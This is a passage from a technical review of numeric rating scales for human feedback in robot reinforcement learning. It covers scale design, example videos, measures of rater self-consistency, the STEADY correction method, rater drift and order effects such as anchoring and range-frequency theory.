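|---|---|
| Walker | 21 of 22 |
| Quadruped | 22 of 22 |
| Cheetah | 7 of 22 |

On Quadruped, more points were no longer a disadvantage. On Cheetah, two points were now usually better than six, although the human rater had done badly with two. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In another simulated task, Kharyal and colleagues found that White and colleagues' method depended strongly on the number of classes, while their own gave steady results. The best number of points therefore seems to depend on the task and the fitting method at least as much as on the rater. Five to seven points is a reasonable default, but the support for it comes mainly from questionnaire research.

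### Putting the points into words

Besides "bad", "neutral" and "good", White and colleagues suggest "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good" for four points, and the same labels with "ok" in the middle for five. Such labels are easy to understand and work for any task, but each rater has to decide how good "good" is, and raters differ on this. A middle label adds another ambiguity, because "neutral" can mean average, mixed or "I couldn't tell". A separate button for skipping a clip removes the last meaning.

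Labels can instead describe what the rater would see. Work psychologists have used such labels since Smith and Kendall (1963) developed them for rating nurses in *Retranslation of Expectations*, and now call the result a *behaviourally anchored rating scale*. One group of head nurses wrote down examples of good and bad behaviour, and another group sorted the examples back into the qualities they were meant to illustrate. Judges then placed each example on the scale. Smith and Kendall kept only the examples on which people largely agreed. Designers could do the same for a robot by writing descriptions of real clips, shuffling them, and dropping any that a second group places at a different point on the scale.

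Kharyal and colleagues gave their raters something similar for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the worst clips, the robot fell over immediately. Above these came clips in which it briefly tried to stand, then clips with a single hop, and finally clips with several hops and no fall.

Lee and colleagues describe all five of their points, from "no success" to "perfect completion". The difficult boundary is between 3 (good progress, but the attempt violates a major requirement or several requirements) and 4 (it misses one minor requirement). Two later projects with AI raters added wording to clarify this boundary. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) counts the wrong object or the wrong position as a major fault and attributes the consistency of its ratings to this definition. The prompt in *D&A* (2026) caps the rating at 3 if the attempt misses a major requirement. Neither paper shows how much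 the wording would help human raters. Raters using the scale also judge only the final state and ignore time, so a robot that wanders for a minute before finishing still gets a 5. The scale is therefore suitable for rating completion, but not for rating how close a trajectory is to optimal.

The evidence for behavioural descriptions is mixed. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) reviewed the research in *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* and found little evidence that scales with such descriptions beat simpler ones. But the supervisors in such studies had to summarize months of work from memory, whereas a clip rater judges a few seconds of video right after watching it. Descriptions might help clip raters more, but this is a guess.

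### Letting the rater change the scale

A rater who gives an early clip the lowest mark may later see a much worse one. Kharyal and colleagues therefore let participants choose their own number of points (they used between 4 and 12) and extend the scale, for instance by giving a −1 after an earlier 0, so that a new kind of failure doesn't have to go into an existing class. However, a 3 from one participant has no fixed relation to a 3 from another, and the researchers warn against comparing the raw numbers.

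In their Walker simulations, the researchers used a more controlled version. They used sixteen classes for the first 40 ratings, eight of which covered the lowest tenth of the range of returns, where an agent's early attempts fall. They then merged those eight into three. This makes the scale more detailed around the agent's current performance without moving the remaining boundaries. However, a human rater would first have to learn all sixteen classes, and nobody has tested whether that is practical.

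### Choosing example videos

Example videos can reduce the room for interpretation that descriptions leave. White and colleagues showed their participants, who didn't know the simulated robots, samples of desired and undesired behaviour. Such samples roughly fix the two ends of the scale, but raters can disagree most about what lies in between, so at least one example should show a middling attempt. An easy way to make partial attempts, used by Lee and colleagues, is to cut videos of successful ones short. A successful press that ends just before contact shows what "almost there" looks like. Shortened videos don't show how a real agent fails, so designers should add examples of real failures as soon as they have them.

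If a full mark is supposed to mean optimal, the example for the top rating matters most. Early in training the agent has produced nothing good, so this example has to come from a person steering the robot or from a hand-written controller. If the example is mediocre, raters will learn to give mediocre attempts full marks.

Liu and colleagues displayed four earlier attempts, with their scores, beside each new one. Two had similar predicted returns and two followed a similar path. Users could also revise the old scores. Showing earlier attempts probably makes ratings more consistent, but it turns rating into something close to a comparison, and an error in an old score can spread to new ones. A fixed set of examples avoids this spread of errors. If all raters also score those examples, the examples can serve as reference trajectories that link the raters' scales.

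### Signs of a badly chosen scale

A simple count of how often each point occurs reveals many problems, although every pattern also has a harmless explanation.

| Pattern | Possible fault in the scale | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most ratings at the bottom | The lowest point covers too much | The agent is still bad |
| Most ratings at the top | Full marks are too easy to get | The agent has mastered the task |
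| An unused point | The rater can't tell it from its neighbours | The agent never behaves that way |
| Peaks at 0, 5 and 10 | There are more points than the rater can distinguish | Attempts happen to fall into three groups |

To find out whether a rater sees differences among clips given the same rating, a researcher can ask the rater to sort ten of them from worst to best, twice. If the two orders largely agree, the rater sees differences that the scale is too coarse to record. If they don't, adding points to that part of the scale won't help.

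Ratings can also pile up at one value because of the choice of clips. Most of the robot videos that Lee and colleagues started with were successful demonstrations, which all got a 5. They added shortened videos and videos paired with instructions that the robot had not followed. Without these additions, the average error of their smaller reward model on the test videos rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

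### A scale for the button task

Suppose the robot arm starts every attempt in the same position and has ten seconds to press the button, which lights up when it is fully down. The best known attempt takes three seconds. The rater watches the whole attempt and answers the question "How close did the arm come to the best it could have done?" on this scale:

| Rating | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
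| 6 | The button lights up within about three seconds, and the arm moves straight to it |
| 5 | The button lights up within about five seconds, after a small detour or pause |
| 4 | The button lights up later than that, for instance after a first miss |
| 3 | The arm touches the button but doesn't push it all the way down |
| 2 | The arm comes within a hand's width of the button but doesn't touch it |
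| 1 | The arm moves towards the button but stays further away than that |
| 0 | The arm never gets closer to the button than it was at the start |

The rater can first decide whether the button lit up, which narrows the score to 4 to 6 if it did and 0 to 3 if it didn't, and then choose within that range. Failed attempts are rated by how close the arm came to the button, even if it then moved away. Example videos for 0, 3 and 6 show the ends and middle of the scale, and a fourth for 4 clarifies the boundary between failure and success.

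Early in training, the button may never light up. A two-point scale would then give every attempt the same rating and carry no information. A scale with more points carries up to 1.5 bits per rating if half the attempts get a 0, 30% get a 1 and 20% get a 2.

This scale is only ordinal, since going from 3 to 4 turns a failure into a success, while going from 5 to 6 saves a couple of seconds. The agent may also learn to do better than the example for 6, for instance by pressing the button in two seconds. The rater then needs a separate box to tick for "better than the example for 6", which records the improvement without changing what the old ratings meant.

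## Checking whether a rater gives the same trajectory the same rating twice

Clear labels and good example videos don't help much if a rater gives an attempt a 4 today and a 7 tomorrow. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by showing a rater some clips twice and comparing the ratings, even if they don't know the correct rating of any clip. They rarely do this, at least in language processing. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

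### Planting the repeats

Before a session, the researcher picks some clips to repeat and mixes the copies in with new ones, without telling the rater or showing the old rating. The repeated clips should cover the whole range of quality, because a rater who is consistent on very bad attempts may still be inconsistent on middling ones. Each copy should also come late enough that the rater has to judge it again rather than remember the first rating.

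Nobody has established how long to wait before asking a rater to rate the same trajectory again. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* (Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) describes gaps ranging from the same day to a week. In two studies reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues, one of which used ratings on a scale, raters agreed with themselves less as the gap grew. Repeating a rating after a short gap mostly measures momentary noise, while a long gap also includes any slow change in the rater's standards, so it makes sense to use both.

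In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether people answered consistently when asked which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six questions appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the facts and swapped left and right so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. Mirroring the video might similarly disguise a repeated robot clip.

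The method needs no outside expert, because *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes annotators as the experts on their own earlier labels. For the same reason, it can't show whether the ratings are accurate, since a rater who gives every clip a 7 is perfectly consistent.

### Measuring the agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of repeated clips that get the same rating both times. It counts a change from 6 to 7 the same as a change from 0 to 10. *Agreement within a tolerance* also counts small changes as agreement, but the choice of tolerance is arbitrary and its meaning depends on the scale. Two random ratings fall within one point of each other 52% of the time on a five-point scale and 26% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10.

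Both measures therefore include some agreement by luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the usual corrections, many of which have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Cohen's kappa* calculates $P_e$ from how often the rater uses each answer. *Weighted kappa* also gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, and with $x_i$ and $y_i$ as the first and second rating of clip $i$, it is

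$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (x_i - y_j)^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same clip. The denominator is the average squared difference between the first rating of one clip and the second rating of a randomly chosen clip.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips. With many clips, it coincides with quadratic weighted kappa, according to *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*. It has ten versions, and Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that specialists don't agree on which one suits repeated measurements. For one rater who repeats the same items, Królikowska and colleagues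 recommend a two-way mixed-effects model with "absolute agreement". The alternative, "consistency", ignores a constant shift between the two rounds of ratings, as does ordinary correlation.

The *change in the mean* is the average second rating minus the average first rating. It shows whether the rater has become stricter or more generous, but it doesn't measure random errors, because they cancel out.

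Suppose a rater sees six clips twice, and every rating moves by exactly one point:

| Case | First ratings | Second ratings | Exact | Within 1 | Weighted kappa | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, varied clips | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 2, 2, 5, 5, 8, 8 | 0% | 100% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Constant shift, varied clips | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.93 | +1 |
| Random errors, similar clips | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4, 6, 5, 7, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.14 | 0 |

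Only the change in the mean rating distinguishes random errors from a constant shift, which a reward model can't average out.

The kappa in the bottom row is low because the clips are so alike that errors of one point hide the differences between them. The rater's errors are no larger than before. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) shows the same effect in agreement between raters. Four people rated how far chatbots had recognized a user's delusions. The agreement coefficient was 0.84 for one chatbot and below zero for four others, whose answers hardly varied, even though the raters agreed most on those four. Clips of a robot that fails in the same way all day could produce the same result. It is therefore worth reporting the size of the differences in points next to any coefficient.

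### Ninety people and a robot arm

In the most detailed test of this kind with a robot, Yu and colleagues had half of 90 crowdworkers judge each clip as good or bad and the other half rate it from 0 to 10. Everyone watched the same 200 three-second clips of a humanoid robot trying to press a button. The clips came from six attempts by a partly trained policy, three of them successful. The second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. Participants got no hint of this, and three robot experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

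| Result | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Within 1 point | | 58.2% |
| Within 2 points | | 77.7% |
| Raters whose average moved by more than 5% of the scale | 33 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Raters whose answers changed significantly | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Share of the other raters from whom a rater differed significantly, on average | 58.1% | 84.4% |
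| Average time for the study | 29 min 22 s | 29 min 56 s |

By these figures, about 22% of the 0-to-10 ratings changed by three points or more, on a task that Yu and colleagues chose because it was easy to understand.

The averages of 74 of the 90 raters moved, 48 of them upwards. Some of this movement is noise. A typical good-or-bad rater changed about 24 of 100 answers. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the average would still move by more than 5% for roughly three raters in ten, so chance could explain perhaps 14 of the 33 shifts among these raters. On the 0 to 10 scale, independent random errors of the size seen here would rarely move an average of 100 ratings by more than half a point, so most of the 41 shifts on that scale, which happened within half an hour, are probably real.

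The counts of significant changes, 27 against 15, are harder to compare because a finer scale gives a statistical test more information. The same change in attitude is easier to detect in ratings from 0 to 10 than in good-or-bad answers. Differences between raters are also easier to detect on the finer scale, and researchers need to correct for them when they pool ratings.

The instability didn't clearly make the finer ratings less informative. Yu and colleagues correlated the feedback with three quantities that learning algorithms are designed to extract from it: a normalized version of the action's value (for TAMER), the action's rank among the alternatives (for Policy Shaping) and its advantage (for COACH). They found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the three correlations. This is some reassurance that unstable ratings can still track quality, though it doesn't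 prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

### Correcting the percentages for chance

Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in self-agreement vanishes once small mismatches count as agreement, since 77.7% is about the same as 76.3%. But a tolerance of two points makes agreement by luck much more likely. If raters used all answers equally often, the correction would look like this:

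| Measure | Observed | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, same answer | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10, same answer | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| 0 to 10, within 1 | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| 0 to 10, within 2 | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

On these numbers the conclusion survives, and the 0 to 10 scale even comes out slightly ahead at the widest tolerance.

Real raters don't use all answers equally often, though. Suppose the people with the finer scale only gave ratings from 5 to 10, spread evenly. Two random answers would then fall within two points of each other 67% of the time, and the corrected values would drop to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.33. If the group with the two-option scale answered "good" 70% of the time, its corrected value would be 0.44, higher than the finer scale's at every tolerance. The published percentages therefore aren't enough to tell which scale people used more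 consistently. It would help to calculate a weighted kappa from each rater's own answers, or to split the 0 to 10 ratings into a low and a high half and check how often a clip moves from one half to the other.

The repeated clips also came in the same order, so nearly every clip followed the same clips both times. These figures therefore don't measure how much ratings change when the surrounding clips change.

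### Whole attempts and written answers

Each of these clips showed a single action, a movement of four or five centimetres in one direction. It's hard to say whether a small move to the left deserves a 6 or a 7. A whole attempt ends with the button pressed or not pressed, which should make it easier to rate consistently, although the rater also has to weigh speed, detours and near misses against each other. We therefore can't assume that Yu and colleagues' figures apply to whole trajectories.

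In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) repeated whole trajectories. Participants watched a robot drive through a room with people in it and rated the drive on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Everyone was supposed to rate the same 15 control items, five of which appeared twice. Of the 34 people who rated all of them, the researchers dropped 8 because the weighted kappa between their first and second ratings was below 0.1, which is at best barely better than chance. A second check found 6 raters who deviated too far from the group. Some people evidently failed both checks, because 22 raters remained, with 4,402 of the original 6,481 ratings.

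That looks worse than the button study, but five repeats are very few, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues warn. If a rater gives five clips 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 the first time and 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 the second time, the weighted kappa is 0.94. If the rater gets distracted during the last clip and gives it a 3 instead of an 8, the kappa falls to 0.17. Some of the eight may have been decent raters who slipped once. The researchers set the minimum so low for this reason, but a low minimum also lets some poor raters through.

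Indirect evidence suggests that ratings of whole attempts can be much steadier. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts rated robot attempts from 1 to 10 based on completion, smoothness, collisions and efficiency. The intraclass correlation for a single expert's rating was 0.88. This measures agreement between experts, but an expert's random errors lower it just as they lower agreement with the expert's own earlier ratings, so self-agreement over a short period should be at least about that high. The experts probably agreed more because they had explicit criteria and were told whether the attempt had succeeded.

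Results for written answers vary widely. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate machine translations on a five-point scale and repeated 200 of the translations. Average self-agreement was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A separate group that chose between two translations reached 0.51, but the difference was not significant. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a delay, all the second ratings were within one point of the first. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 people labelled short texts twice, two weeks apart, choosing between two or three labels. They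 gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so this is probably a low estimate.

### What to do about inconsistent raters

Dropping the least consistent raters can raise agreement among the rest. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the 8 students with a self-agreement of at least 0.49, agreement between students rose from 0.28 to 0.51, after correcting for how each student used the scale. Removing the translations with the most scattered ratings instead raised it only to 0.32.

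But inconsistency isn't always the rater's fault. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) interprets self-agreement near chance as a sign that the person has no real opinion on the question. If many raters rate the same clip inconsistently, it makes more sense to drop the clip or improve the descriptions of the scale points than to drop the raters. A rater who is inconsistent on every clip, including obvious failures, is more likely to be inattentive.

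AI raters usually pass this test easily. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI grader labeled 556 checklist items three times and gave 553 of them the same label every time. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* recommends repeating the question like this to choose the number of classes for a new task. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a model repeated its own scores better than people did, but the paper warns that a model may also repeat the same bias every time. People can do this too, and a rater who always overlooks the robot brushing against a glass will still get a high kappa.

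### STEADY, a repair for unstable ratings

Yu and colleagues also proposed STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics"), a method for learning from inconsistent ratings. It assumes that a rater has two overlapping ranges on the scale, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't, and estimates both ranges from the ratings.

1. STEADY collects the first 20 ratings. Those above their average form the good group, and the rest form the bad group.
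2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure of distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other.
3. If the new rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' centres, the groups overlap too much. STEADY then generally swaps the lowest rating in the good group with the highest in the bad group.
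4. The new rating gets a confidence weight. The weight is above 1 if the rating lies on the far side of its group's centre, away from the other group, and below 1 if it lies on the near side.
5. The learning algorithm receives this weight as the reward, with a plus sign for the good group and a minus sign for the bad one.

A generous rater might have a good group of 9, 9, 10 and 10 and a bad group of 6, 6 and 7. As long as the groups don't overlap, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their averages. Adding a new 7 to the good group gives averages of 9.0 and 6.3, a distance of 2.7. Adding it to the bad group gives 9.5 and 6.5, a distance of 3.0. The second distance is larger, so STEADY counts this rater's 7 as bad, whereas a fixed cut at 5 would count it as good.

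The weight depends on $p$, the share of the group's distribution between the two centres, and $q$, the share between the group's own centre and the new rating. It is $1 + p + q$ on the far side and $1 - p + q$ on the near side. The second formula seems odd because it gives the largest weights to the most doubtful of the doubtful ratings, since $q$ grows as a rating gets closer to the other group.

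To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns in this task could range from −50 to 14. The average return with STEADY was higher than with every other treatment of the feedback:

| Compared with | Gain in average return |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad feedback | 4.22 |
| Raw ratings, minus 5 | 5.12 |
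| Ratings cut into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Ratings cut at the average of the last 20 | 6.07 |

The robot learned more from ratings from 0 to 10 than from good-or-bad answers, but only after this treatment. Without it, the robot learned slightly less from the ratings. None of the alternatives uses STEADY's groups without its weights, so it isn't clear whether the groups or the weights produce the gain. The moving average adapts fastest to a rater whose standards change, yet it performed worst, probably because the clips came in sequence. After a run of good moves, another good move can fall below the recent average.

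Nobody seems to have tried STEADY on ratings of whole trajectories. Its output depends on the rater's other ratings, so it would discard some of the information a rating is supposed to provide. A 10 would mean "well into this rater's good range" rather than "optimal". STEADY also keeps using all past ratings, so after a thousand of them, a new one hardly moves the groups. If a rater slowly becomes stricter, more and more decent attempts will end up in the bad group.

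### Fatigue and slow drift

Yu and colleagues point out that their study was short and repeated each clip only once. A real project may need the same rater for weeks, but the evidence on longer periods comes from studies of other kinds of judgement.

A long run of identical ratings can mean that a tired rater is clicking the same answer each time, or that the robot has started to behave consistently. Only repeating clips can distinguish the two explanations. The rater's speed may not reveal much either. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no visible relation between how fast people labelled the mood of tweets and how well they agreed.

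In the same study, annotators agreed much more when they labelled a tweet at around the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last labels. The 0.98 is suspiciously high, and the annotators may have been working together. Labelling was also more spread out over time in the later batches. These results are consistent with standards that drift from day to day, but they don't prove that standards drifted.

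In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity on a numerical scale and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either annotator's second scores did with their own first ones. Both seem to have moved towards a common standard. Some of this convergence is to be expected, since many of the texts were chosen because the first scores had been far apart.

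Keswani and colleagues have the best data on slow change, from 404 people who answered the kidney questions in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12). For the 153 least stable people, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting their answers over time. These were comparisons about a moral question, but a reward model trained on last month's ratings could become less accurate in the same way.

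To detect drift, a researcher can show raters the same reference trajectories in every session. Suppose a rater's average for the agent's new trajectories rises from 4 in the first week to 5.5 in the third, while their average for the reference trajectories falls by 0.5. The rater has become stricter by half a point, so the agent has improved by about 2 points on the original standard, not 1.5. This assumes that the whole scale has shifted equally, which the researcher can check by seeing whether ratings of good and bad reference trajectories fell by the same amount.

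Ten repeats are too few to detect a half-point shift in a rater's mean rating. Judging from the percentages in the button study, the difference between two ratings of the same clip had a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, so the mean change over ten repeats has a standard error of about 0.6. Detecting the shift would take about 64 repeats. If whole attempts get steadier ratings and the standard deviation is 1 point, 16 are enough. White and colleagues' participants rated about 420 clips in half an hour. At that pace, 16 repeats would take up 4% of a session and 64 would take up 15%.

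Once a researcher has found drift, the remedy depends on its cause. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the answers whether these participants were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. If the rater was tired, the late ratings are worse than the early ones and need correcting or repeating after a break. If the rater has instead learned what good behaviour looks like, the early clips need new ratings. The researcher can easily find out by asking raters why they changed their minds about a few repeated clips, once the session is over and it no longer matters if they know that clips were repeated.

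## How earlier trajectories shift a rating

A rater's standard can also move because of the clips they have just watched, even if they are neither tired nor any wiser than before. Psychologists distinguish several such effects, and these don't all push in the same direction. Suppose a rater sees attempt D, with its return of 6, after a run of poor attempts:

| Effect | What moves the rating | D's rating after poor attempts |
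|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first example or number the rater met | Lower, if that was low |
| Assimilation | The last attempt, or the rating it got | Lower |
| Contrast | Other recent attempts | Higher |
| Range effect | All the attempts seen so far | Higher |

Assimilation and contrast can cancel out, so a rater whose average looks stable may still be reacting strongly to the order of the clips.

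### Anchoring on a number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of the participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

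In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. This experiment is a bit closer to rating clips because the anchor came from the order of the material.

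But neither task involves watching anything, and a rater who can see the robot miss the button needs a starting number much less than someone guessing an unfamiliar statistic does. It still seems sensible to hide unnecessary numbers from raters, since doing so takes almost no effort. A slider that starts at 5 could act as an anchor, and so could the reward model's own prediction next to the clip.

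### Assimilation and contrast

The best evidence on the effect of the previous item comes from experiments with very simple stimuli. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) had 120 students identify tones by their rank in pitch. Each student heard 840 tones, drawn in random order from a set of 6, 8 or 10, and saw the correct number after every answer. Their answers leaned towards the previous tone and, more weakly, away from the tones before it.

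Stewart and colleagues explain this by assuming that people don't compare a tone with a stored scale at all. They judge how far it is from the previous tone and add that difference to the previous correct answer. But traces of earlier differences get mixed into the current one. If $S_n$ is the correct number for tone $n$, $F_{n-1}$ is the correct answer shown after the previous tone and $R_n$ is the student's answer, then, leaving out random noise and a scale factor close to 1,

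$$R_n = F_{n-1} + (S_n - S_{n-1}) + \alpha_1 (S_{n-1} - S_{n-2}) + \alpha_2 (S_{n-2} - S_{n-3}) + \dots$$

In this experiment $\alpha_1$ was about 0.11 and $\alpha_2$ about 0.10, and later coefficients were smaller. If a student hears tones 2, 2 and 8, followed by tone 5, the predicted answer is 8 − 3 + 0.11 × 6, or about 5.7. After tones 8, 8 and 2, the prediction for the same tone is about 4.3.

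A clip rater never sees a correct answer. Stewart and colleagues assume that people without feedback use their own last answer instead, so mistakes carry over. If a rater gives attempt E a 9 when it deserves an 8, and then judges D to be two points worse, D gets a 7 instead of a 6. This fits older experiments, where people without feedback depended more on their previous answers and the contrast with earlier items turned into assimilation. When Stewart and colleagues removed the feedback in a simulation of their model, the information that an answer gave about the tone fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits.

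This model is controversial. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that it doesn't predict how long people take to answer. They also found that people were more accurate after large jumps between items, which they said the model can't explain without getting other effects wrong. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this improvement but underestimates it. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the model. The dispute is about how order affects people's answers. Order had a strong effect in every experiment of this kind that Stewart and colleagues know of, except where people made no mistakes.

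It's less clear how much of this applies to rating robots. Most people can't remember a pitch for long, but they can easily remember that the button has to light up. Assimilation should therefore be weaker for attempts that clearly succeed or fail and stronger for those in between.

A two-point scale doesn't avoid the problem. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2002) describes another experiment, in which people sorted simple stimuli into two categories. They classified a borderline stimulus more accurately after an extreme member of the other category than after an extreme member of its own. By analogy, a rater may call a doubtful grasp "good" right after a hopeless one and "bad" right after a perfect one.

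*Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) examined ratings made outside the laboratory: 2.2 million of businesses on Yelp and 4.2 million of films and television on Amazon. It found contrast, meaning that ratings were biased away from the reviewer's previous ratings, and the bias faded over several reviews. Businesses, films and television shows are at least as complex as a robot clip, but reviewers choose what to review and may wait weeks between reviews, while a clip rater sees a new clip every few seconds.

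### The same sessions in both orders

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that the order of the examples biases numerical feedback. They cite *Rating vs. Preference* (2011), a study by Yannakakis and Hallam of how people experience games.

In its larger experiment, 76 children played 90-second versions of a physical game on interactive floor tiles. They rated each version for fun from 0 to 10, and after every pair they said which had been more fun. They played the pairs in both orders. Yannakakis and Hallam measured the effect of order as

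$$r_o = \frac{K - J}{N},$$

where $K$ counts the cases in which a child favoured the first session both times, $J$ counts those in which a child favoured the second session both times, and $N$ is the number of usable cases. The result was −0.381 for ratings (p = 0.0097) and −0.102 for comparisons (p = 0.224). So the ratings favoured whichever version came second, while the comparisons showed no significant effect. But the figures for the ratings correspond to only 21 usable cases, with nine children's pairs favouring the second session both times and one favouring the first.

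In the other experiment, 36 adults played a computer game and rated seven feelings on a five-point scale. Order significantly affected the ratings of fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, but did not significantly affect any of the comparisons. Players rated the second session higher for fun, boredom and relaxation, and the first higher for challenge. For all seven questions together, $r_o$ was −0.090 for ratings and −0.112 for comparisons, and neither was significant.

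This is thin support for a general claim that order affects ratings more than comparisons. The participants were also rating their own experience, and someone who plays a game twice may really find it less challenging the second time, whereas a recorded trajectory is the same on every viewing.

### Adapting to the whole range

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory covers the effect of everything a rater has seen, not just the last few items. Parducci (1965) proposed it in *Category Judgment*, and psychologists have tested it mostly on simple stimuli such as squares of different sizes. According to the theory, a rating is a compromise between two habits. People place an item by its position between the worst and the best they have seen, and they also try to use all the points on the scale about equally often, which makes the rating depend on the item's rank. For an item of value $S$ among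 $N$ items,

$$J = w\,\frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} + (1 - w)\,\frac{\text{rank}(S) - 1}{N - 1},$$

where the worst item has rank 1 and $w$ is the weight of the range part. Multiplying $J$ by 10 gives a rating from 0 to 10.

With equal weights ($w = 0.5$), an attempt with a return of 6 gets a rating of 10 among attempts with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because it is the best of the five and both parts equal 1. Among attempts with returns of 4, 8, 9 and 10, the same attempt gets about 2.9. Its range part is (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.33, and its frequency part is 1/4 because it ranks second from the bottom, so the average is 0.29.

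The formula gives these ratings for all the attempts in the two groups:

| Among poor attempts: return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 10 |
| **Among good attempts: return** | **4** | **6** | **8** | **9** | **10** |
| Rating | 0 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 10 |

The ratings are in the correct order within each group. But in the combined dataset, an attempt with a return of 3 has a higher rating than one with a return of 8.

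The example assumes that a rater who sees the second group has completely forgotten the first. A rater who remembered all eight other attempts equally well would give the attempt with a return of 6 a 6.1. A real rating would probably fall somewhere in between, since people carry over some of the old scale even when they judge tones. In experiments by Ward and Lockhead that Stewart and colleagues describe, the researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, and people's judgements were biased towards the scale they had used the day before.

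### Why an improving agent makes this worse

In a psychology experiment, the researcher can randomize the order of the items so that all of them are rated in roughly the same context. In online training, the agent produces the items, and if training works, later ones are better. As raters see better trajectories, they give lower ratings to attempts of the same quality.

In the example above, suppose the agent produces the first group early in training and the second group late. Its average return rises from 2.4 to 7.4, but its average rating rises only from 4.5 to 5.3. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the agent had hardly learned anything.

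If the reward model is trained on the attempt with a return of 6 from both periods, it cannot fit both the 10 and the 2.9. More often, early and late attempts look different, and the model can then fit all the ratings by assigning more reward to some clumsy early behaviour than to competent late behaviour. An agent trained on that reward may stop improving or return to its earlier behaviour.

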